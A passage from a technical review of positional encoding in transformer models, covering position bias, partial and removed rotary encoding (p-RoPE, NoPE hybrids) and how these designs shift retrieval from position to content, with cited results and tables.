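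Further training can reduce the weakness in the middle. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Tencent's open model Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on longer texts. At first, in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model predicted a hidden fact worst when the fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through. These errors fell substantially as training continued. Developers often raise RoPE's base at this stage, which could explain part of such an improvement, but the causal mask and the residual connections stay the same.

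### Models without a causal mask

If the causal mask were the only source of primacy, models without one should not favour the start. Many embedding models can be used to test this because they are bidirectional encoders, which have no causal mask. Embedding models turn a document into a single vector, which search engines compare with the vector of a query.

In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested two such encoders, mGTE and jina-v3. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, put them in many orders, and compared the document's vector with the vector of each article alone. Whichever article came first was represented best, and the second and third were usually represented worst. The effect appeared in all six languages tested.

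The causal mask cannot be the cause here, but the position encoding might be. mGTE takes the document's vector from a special token at the start, so an encoding that favours nearby tokens would favour the beginning of the document. In the last six layers, this token attended more to the first 128 tokens of text than to any later block of the same size. But jina-v3 averages the vectors of all tokens and showed the same bias, so the special token's position cannot fully explain it.

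Training data probably contribute to position bias. The first article's advantage was clearly smaller in English and Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean and Hindi, although each model uses the same architecture and encoding for every language. Documents often put their main point first, which would teach a model to rely on the beginning.

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, tested this explanation on models that match images with captions. They kept one segment of a caption, replaced the rest with padding, and moved the segment to different positions. Long-CLIP, which uses learned position embeddings, found the right image most often when the segment came first, whichever segment it was. Moving the opening segment to the end reduced the success rate from 58% to 28%. In a version trained on captions with shuffled sentences, the rate fell only to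 38%. The order of information in the training captions therefore explained about a third of the drop.

The same study is one of the few to compare encodings. When the opening segment moved from the first to the third of six positions, Long-CLIP's success rate fell from 58% to 49%, while that of TULIP, a related model with RoPE, fell from 66% to 7%. Wu and Albreiki conclude that the encoding strongly affects the bias, but TULIP is also larger and was trained differently. Neither model would normally be given a caption that starts with a long stretch of padding, so the test may partly measure the effect of unfamiliar input. The text encoders in this family also normally have a causal mask, so the comparison does not separate the encoding's effect from the mask's.

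The image encoders have no causal mask. The researchers moved one strip of an image to different positions. For five of the seven strips, Long-CLIP did best when the strip was at the beginning or end, although the most useful information is usually in the centre of an image. Its text and image encoders both use learned position embeddings, but the text encoder is biased only towards the beginning. So neither the type of encoding nor the location of the most useful content determines the bias.

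### Changing the encoding

The most direct way to find out what an encoding contributes is to change it in a trained model. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) did this in two older models with RoPE, Llama and GPT-J. When these models classify a text from labelled examples in the prompt, they tend to favour the labels of the last examples. The paper reduced the positional part of the attention scores in the heads that carry label information and measured how much accuracy varied with the order of the examples.

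The variation fell on all five datasets in both models. The average standard deviation of accuracy dropped from 0.31 to 0.24 in Llama and from 0.38 to 0.34 in GPT-J. Position in these heads therefore caused some of the recency bias, but most of the variation remained. The paper suggests that earlier layers also contribute.

Zhenyu Zhang and colleagues introduced Ms-PoE (multi-scale positional encoding) in *Found in the Middle* (2024) to improve a model's use of the middle of its input without retraining. It compresses the distances between tokens, as position interpolation does, but by a different amount in each head, so distant text appears closer in some heads while others keep finer distinctions between neighbours. Compression slows the rotation, which in Wu and colleagues' theory weakens the bias towards recent tokens, so Ms-PoE should help the model use earlier parts of the text. Herasimchyk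 and colleagues describe such methods as effective in practice.

Even so, the success of such a method would not show that RoPE caused the problem, because changing the encoding can also compensate for a bias that comes from the mask or the data. Likewise, changing something else can compensate for a bias that comes from the encoding. Another paper called *Found in the Middle* (2024), by Hsieh and colleagues, leaves the encoding alone. Its method moves a meaningless passage through the input to measure how much attention each position receives regardless of content, then subtracts this positional bias from the model's attention. According to Chowdhury, this significantly improved the use of information in the middle. Schuhmacher and colleagues did something similar for mGTE by giving each block of 128 tokens the same total attention from the start token, which made the document's vector represent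 its articles more evenly.

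## What changes when rotary encoding is removed from some layers or dimensions?

Models can work with much less rotation than standard RoPE applies. In several experiments, rotating only a tenth of each head's dimensions, or leaving one layer in four unrotated, made next-word prediction little or no worse. Unrotated layers also improved many kinds of retrieval from long texts, but they made models rely less on an item's position and more on its content. This helps when a text contains several items to find and hurts when similar entries could be mistaken for the right one.

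### Which models rotate less

Cohere's Command R7B follows every three layers of sliding-window attention with one global layer. The sliding-window layers use RoPE, and each token in them attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. The global layer covers the whole text and has no position encoding (NoPE). SmolLM3 also leaves every fourth layer without an encoding, but all its layers cover the whole text. Raschka lists Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B as other models that use NoPE selectively.

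According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 uses ordinary RoPE in its local layers but rotates only a quarter of the dimension pairs in its global layers.

Kimi K3 goes furthest, using no positional encoding (NoPE) in any layer. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context, built on a recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, and knows of no earlier frontier-level model that used NoPE throughout. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps the KDA layers and replaces the full-attention layers with sparse attention.

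The table compares these designs with Gemma 3, which rotates everything but at different speeds, and Qwen3.5 4B, whose configuration comes from *Shifting Mechanisms*.

| Model | Most layers | Share of layers | Remaining layers, with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | RoPE, 4,096-token window | 3 in 4 | NoPE |
| SmolLM3 | RoPE, full context | 3 in 4 | NoPE |
| Gemma 3 | RoPE, 1,024-token window | 5 in 6 | RoPE with a larger base |
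| Gemma 4 31B | RoPE, 1,024-token window | 5 in 6 | A quarter of the pairs rotate |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Recurrent | 3 in 4 | Some pairs rotate |
| Kimi K3 | Recurrent | 69 in 93 | NoPE |

### Rotating only some dimensions

Slow pairs mainly match content, but they still rotate, so in a long enough text even matching queries and keys drift out of alignment. Barbero and colleagues therefore proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. Setting p to 1 gives RoPE and setting it to 0 gives NoPE. With the notation of the section on rotary encoding, the score becomes

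√d · s(m) = Σ |qₜ| |kₜ| cos(ωₜ m + δₜ) + Σ qₜ · kₜ

The first sum covers the rotated pairs, and the second covers the unrotated ones. Only the first depends on the offset m, so the second can match content equally well at any distance.

They tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with a context of 8,000 tokens. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

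| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated instead | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated improved perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and by almost nothing on FlanV2. At this text length, the result shows that the slowest rotations can be dispensed with, but it is weaker evidence that removing them helps. Removing them is expected to help with much longer texts, which Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test.

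Gemma 4 uses p = 0.25, the value that did worse than RoPE in this experiment, but applies it only in the global layers. The local layers, which make up most of the network, still rotate every pair. The global layers use a base of 1 million, so the slowest pair that still rotates completes a turn in roughly 200 tokens. The rotating pairs therefore can't produce a steady preference for near or distant text over thousands of tokens.

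Leaving some dimensions unrotated also saves memory. In most Gemma 4 models, the global layers reuse their keys as values. Rotation would normally make the two differ, but according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), it leaves three quarters of the dimension pairs in these layers unchanged. Storing each vector once, plus a rotated copy of a quarter of it, takes 1.25 times the memory of one vector instead of 2 times, which matches the 37.5% saving that Google DeepMind reports.

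On a long-context retrieval test with eight items hidden in 128,000 tokens, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.4, up from 13.5 for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 4 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its training differs in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much p-RoPE contributed.

Partial RoPE means rotating only a share of each head's dimensions. That share ranges from 25% in GPT-J, Pythia and Qwen3-Next to 40% in Phi-2, 50% in GLM-4.5 and 100% in the Llama series. Khan and colleagues traced the popular value of 25% to experiments with a 124-million-parameter model trained on only 82 million tokens.

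Their own runs, described earlier in connection with NoPE, compared shares of rotated dimensions from zero to 100% on 100 billion tokens. Models that rotated 10% or more of their dimensions ended with nearly the same loss as full RoPE. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose heads have 64 dimensions, 10% is about three pairs per head. The model that rotated only one pair per head ended with a higher loss, in the same group as NoPE. The pattern held for two datasets, two architectures and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

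However, the 10% model fell slightly behind those with 25% or more as the training texts grew to 8,192 tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter models differed from one another a little more than the smaller ones did. Scores on nine of ten multiple-choice benchmarks were broadly similar whatever the rotated share. But these tests use short texts, so they don't establish that 10% is enough for long-distance retrieval.

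Like partial rotation, QK-Norm prevented NoPE's sudden jumps in loss, but it may make models worse at retrieving information from long contexts. In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models and tested whether they could find a sentence hidden in 65,000 tokens. A RoPE model scored 9.82 out of 10, and the same model with QK-Norm scored 7.93.

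### Removing rotation from whole layers

Yang and colleagues arrived at Command R7B's design by examining where models attend. They trained a model that alternated RoPE and NoPE layers, then hid a sentence in the middle of a long text and asked the model about it. Although the training procedure had not assigned the two kinds of layer different roles, the NoPE layers put a noticeable share of their attention on the hidden sentence, while the RoPE layers put almost none there. The RoPE layers also weighted recent text even more heavily than the layers of an ordinary RoPE model did.

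Raising RoPE's base usually helps with long texts, but it made this model worse at retrieval. As the base rose from 10,000 to 4 million in fine-tuning, the RoPE layers spread their attention further back, and the NoPE layers' attention to the hidden sentence fell by half. The retrieval score at 128,000 tokens dropped from 8.04 to 6.20. Limiting the RoPE layers to a window of 8,192 tokens instead raised the score to 9.56, compared with 7.40 for a model with RoPE in every layer.

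A window also keeps offsets in the rotated layers within its length, so a longer text produces no unfamiliar angles and the rotations don't need rescaling. The global layers have no rotations to rescale.

For the final comparison, the team trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 5 trillion tokens, extending the context to 128,000 tokens near the end of training. One used RoPE and full context in every layer. The other had three RoPE layers with 4,096-token windows for every full-context NoPE layer. The table shows scores on parts of RULER, the set of artificial long-text tasks.

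| Text length | Retrieval, RoPE | Retrieval, hybrid | Question answering, RoPE | Question answering, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| 64,000 | 89.1 | 92.0 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| 128,000 | 83.0 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 46.0 |
| 256,000 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 30.0 | 42.5 |

On ordinary short benchmarks, the hybrid roughly matched or slightly beat the RoPE model, except for a two-point loss on an easy science test. It also trained nearly twice as fast at 128,000 tokens. Removing the encoding from a quarter of the layers therefore did not cause the losses seen in models without any encoding. But the two models also differ in their windows, so the gain may not come from NoPE alone.

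Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, tested the effect of mixing RoPE and NoPE separately from that of sliding windows, in models of 376 million to 1 billion parameters. Mixing the two without any sliding windows during training lowered the loss and improved performance on long texts. Of the proportions they tried within each layer, three RoPE heads for every NoPE head worked best in most cases. A higher proportion of NoPE made performance on long texts worse.

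A further experiment suggests that retrieval depends on RoPE heads as well as NoPE heads. In models with equal numbers of both, Liu, He and Qiu added random noise to one kind at a time. Noise in the RoPE heads damaged retrieval and reasoning in 4,000-token texts more than the same noise in the NoPE heads. The NoPE heads were more likely to have the right location among their 64 highest scores, but they also spread their attention more widely. The researchers conclude that NoPE heads locate information only coarsely and depend on RoPE heads to reduce noise. This is compatible with the idea that NoPE layers retrieve while RoPE layers handle local text, if a model needs NoPE heads to reach distant text but can't use what they collect without precise local processing.

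Regular patterns such as one layer in four may not be the best choice. Liu, Kong and Liu (2026), in *Where Position Matters*, switched off rotation in one layer at a time in four trained models and measured how much the prediction error rose. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B and two Llama models, the first quarter of the layers accounted for 79% to 94% of the total increase. In Llama 2 7B, 41% came from the second layer alone. The increase was spread more evenly in Qwen3-30B, with 55% from the first quarter and 25% from the last.

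These models had learned to use rotation everywhere, so the test shows what they depend on but not what a new model would need. To design new models, the researchers train a fully rotated model for a tenth of its planned steps, measure which layers gain most from rotation, and give those layers more rotated pairs of dimensions. They report lower validation loss than with other ways of distributing the same number of pairs.

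### How order reaches the unrotated layers

A NoPE layer has no position term in its score, but its inputs can carry information about distance. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, show how sliding-window layers supply it. Suppose a window covers w tokens, all with equal weight, and their values are unrelated. Each output is then an average of the last w values, and two outputs d places apart share w − d of them. The cosine of the angle between the outputs is therefore

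1 − d/w for d < w, and 0 beyond that

With a window of 128, the similarity is 0.92 for tokens ten places apart and 0.5 for tokens 64 places apart, wherever they are in the text. In a model with only global NoPE layers, these values are 0.995 and 0.97 around position 1,000, and they get closer to 1 later in the text. The window thus provides a usable signal of distance that doesn't weaken as the text grows.

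A later NoPE layer can use this signal. If its matrix M gives higher scores to similar vectors, the layer attends more to nearby tokens even without position numbers. In models of 120 million and 350 million parameters, Dawes and colleagues found this preference for nearby tokens before training, and training strengthened it. Smaller windows also strengthened the preference and lowered the loss, but this doesn't prove that the preference caused the lower loss.

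The position signal in hybrids with sliding windows is relative. In an earlier experiment by Puvvada and colleagues, probes could recover absolute position from models with only global NoPE layers, but not from these hybrids. A hybrid's layout can therefore give a layer approximately translation-invariant position information even if that layer has no relative encoding.

In Kimi K3, the recurrent layers play this role. The report on another model with KDA layers, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), explains how they work. Instead of storing a key and value for every token, a KDA layer keeps one matrix of fixed size. For each new token it does the following:

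1. It uses the token's key to look up the value that the matrix currently associates with it.
2. It writes the difference between that value and the new one into the matrix.
3. It lets old content decay, at a separate rate for each row.

The result depends on order because each update acts on the output of the previous ones. Decay also makes it depend on distance, favoring nearby tokens. A row that keeps 90% of its content at each step retains 35% after ten tokens, while one that keeps 99.9% retains 37% after a thousand. The decay rates depend on the text, so the effect of distance varies, whereas in ALiBi it is fixed. Dawes and colleagues found the same preference in NoPE layers that follow KDA layers.

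### Retrieval by position and by content

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra investigated whether these designs change how a model finds an item in its input. They used activation patching, which copies a model's internal vectors from one prompt into its processing of another. Each prompt contains a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about which box contains one of the objects.

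In one example, the first prompt asks about a hat, and the answer is box A, which comes first in the list. In the second prompt, box B comes first, the hat is in box C, and the correct answer to its own question is D. The researchers copy the vectors at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer then reveals what the vectors contained:

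- B means that they pointed to the first place in the list, which is retrieval by position.
- C means that they contained the object to look up, the hat.
- A means that they pointed directly to the box named A.
- D means that the copied vectors had no effect.

The second and third outcomes both count as retrieval by content. The positional ratio is the number of positional outcomes divided by the number of content outcomes. The researchers measured it in 22 models, using lists of 20 items in 29 tasks with 1,000 samples each.

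| Model family | Encoding in global layers | Positional ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | RoPE | 0.82–1.85 |
| Qwen3 | RoPE | 0.72–0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 | RoPE | 0.59–1.05 |
| Gemma 2 | RoPE | 0.65–0.98 |
| Command R7B | NoPE | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 | NoPE | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 | RoPE with a larger base than in local layers | 0.34–0.48 |
| Gemma 4 | p-RoPE | 0.28–0.38 |

The ratio was at least 0.59 for all 13 models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 for all nine hybrids. The gap between the groups is small, and the order doesn't hold in every task. Many answers also fit none of the categories, including 41% of SmolLM3's.

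The table is weak evidence that removing rotation causes the shift. Command R7B and SmolLM3, the only two with layers without encoding, are closest to the RoPE models. Gemma 3 rotates every pair in every layer and still has a lower ratio than either. Its slow rotation in global layers can't fully explain this, because the Qwen models use the same base of 1 million throughout and are among the most positional. The Gemma models may differ for other reasons, such as their training data or small windows.

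Enouen and Galhotra provide better evidence with a controlled comparison of three versions of a 665-million-parameter model. Qiao and colleagues had trained all three with identical settings on 100 billion tokens, in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The first version used RoPE and full context in every layer. The second limited half of the layers to windows of 128 tokens, and the third also removed RoPE from the layers that kept full context. On the box task, the positional ratio was 0.30 in the first version, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third. After training on another 5 billion tokens, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13.

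Sliding windows alone therefore did not lower the ratio, but removing rotation from the global layers roughly halved it. These ratios aren't comparable with those of the 22 models, because the box task favours retrieval by content in all of them. The comparison also didn't include a version with NoPE layers but without windows, so it doesn't show whether the effect requires windows.

To find out why the ratio fell, the researchers trained linear probes on the vectors at the 20 box names to predict each box's place in the list and the object in it. For the 16,000-token models, the probe for place was right 94.8% of the time with RoPE everywhere, 91.6% with windows, and 82.7% with windows and NoPE. The probe for the object stayed at about 99% in all three. Earlier research had found that models retrieve by position in two steps, first marking each item with its place in the list and later looking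 up that mark. When the marks are less reliable, retrieving by content becomes more useful by comparison.

The proposed cause is that the layers with position information attend to only a short stretch of text, while the layers that attend to the whole text have no position information of their own. If so, larger windows should weaken the effect. Command R7B has 4,096-token windows and a relatively high ratio, which fits this prediction, but nobody has tested it in models that differ only in window size.

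Recurrent hybrids may behave differently. Granite-4.0-H 1B, which has nine recurrent layers for each NoPE attention layer, had a ratio of 0.60, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, so removing rotation from the attention layers doesn't always make a model rely on content. However, nearly half of Granite's answers matched none of the known mechanisms, and the study did not include Kimi K3.

### Better at collecting, worse at choosing

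The table shows how the shift affects performance in the same three small models. The scores are for the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, tested at that length. In the last four rows, each text contains four numbers stored under four different keys, and the model must return the number stored under one of those keys. Each key has four words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and the researchers varied how many words the keys had in common.

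| Test | RoPE, full context | Windows, RoPE everywhere | Windows, NoPE in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, all 13 tasks | 47.1 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Return all values stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Return the values for several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Question answering | 38.7 | 36.7 | 43.4 |
| Similar keys, no shared words | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| Similar keys, one shared word | 90.8 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
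| Similar keys, two shared words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| Similar keys, three shared words | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |

The version with NoPE was far better than full RoPE at returning several items, but worse at choosing one of several keys. It trailed by 9 points with no shared words and by 27 points with two. This weakness doesn't show in the overall RULER score because most of the tasks reward finding relevant content. NoPE brought no consistent gain on variable tracking or word counting.

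Enouen and Galhotra attribute the pattern to retrieval by content, possibly because a model retrieving by position needs to compare the keys only once, to find the right place in the list. A model retrieving by content stores something about the key with each number, so if the keys are similar, the stored information may be too.

But in the versions trained on longer texts, the sliding windows caused about two thirds of the loss, although they had hardly changed the positional ratio. Accuracy with no shared words was 96.8% with RoPE and full context, 82.6% with RoPE and windows, and 76.0% with NoPE and windows. With windows and RoPE everywhere, about half of the wrong answers contained none of the four numbers and mostly repeated text, whereas with NoPE, 82% to 94% gave the number for another key. The full RoPE model made this kind of mistake almost as often, so NoPE made an existing confusion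 more frequent instead of creating a new one.

### Stability when text moves

A NoPE layer satisfies a stronger condition than translation invariance. With RoPE, the score of two unchanged vectors stays the same if both tokens move by the same amount. With NoPE, the score is zᵢᵀ M zⱼ / √d, where zᵢ and zⱼ are the layer's input vectors, so it also stays the same if only one token moves. If the vectors are unchanged, moving a passage while the question stays in place can therefore change the scores between them with RoPE but not with NoPE.

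When a passage moves, its tokens keep their scores in a global NoPE layer only if their vectors also stay the same, and only some do. Suppose one local layer with a 128-token window comes before the first global NoPE layer. Each token's vector then depends on that token and the 127 before it. If a 500-token passage moves, the vectors of its first 127 tokens change because their windows include different text. The other 373 keep their vectors, so their scores against an unchanged question stay exactly the same. This no longer holds in deeper layers, because the first global layer mixes information from all earlier text into each token's vector, and the move changes that text.

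The same property makes the layer less precise about order. If a log contains the same status line twice, with the same 127 tokens before each copy, the first global layer must give both copies equal scores, whereas a RoPE layer could score the later one higher. The distance signal from the local layers doesn't distinguish the copies either, because it is zero for both once they are more than a window away from the question.

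Evidence for the stability in whole models is limited. Yang and colleagues placed a hidden sentence at random depths in the text. At 256,000 tokens, their final hybrid scored 9.97 out of 10, so its performance can't have varied much with the sentence's position in this simple task. The RoPE model scored 8.25 at that length. Both scored 9.99 at 128,000 tokens, the longest length in training, so the hybrid's advantage appeared only beyond the training length.

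The probes show that the models' internal information about an item's place in a list became less accurate. This loss is less clear in their answers. The test with similar keys doesn't measure order, since each key differs from the others in at least one word. Asking for the first or last of several identical entries would test the loss directly.
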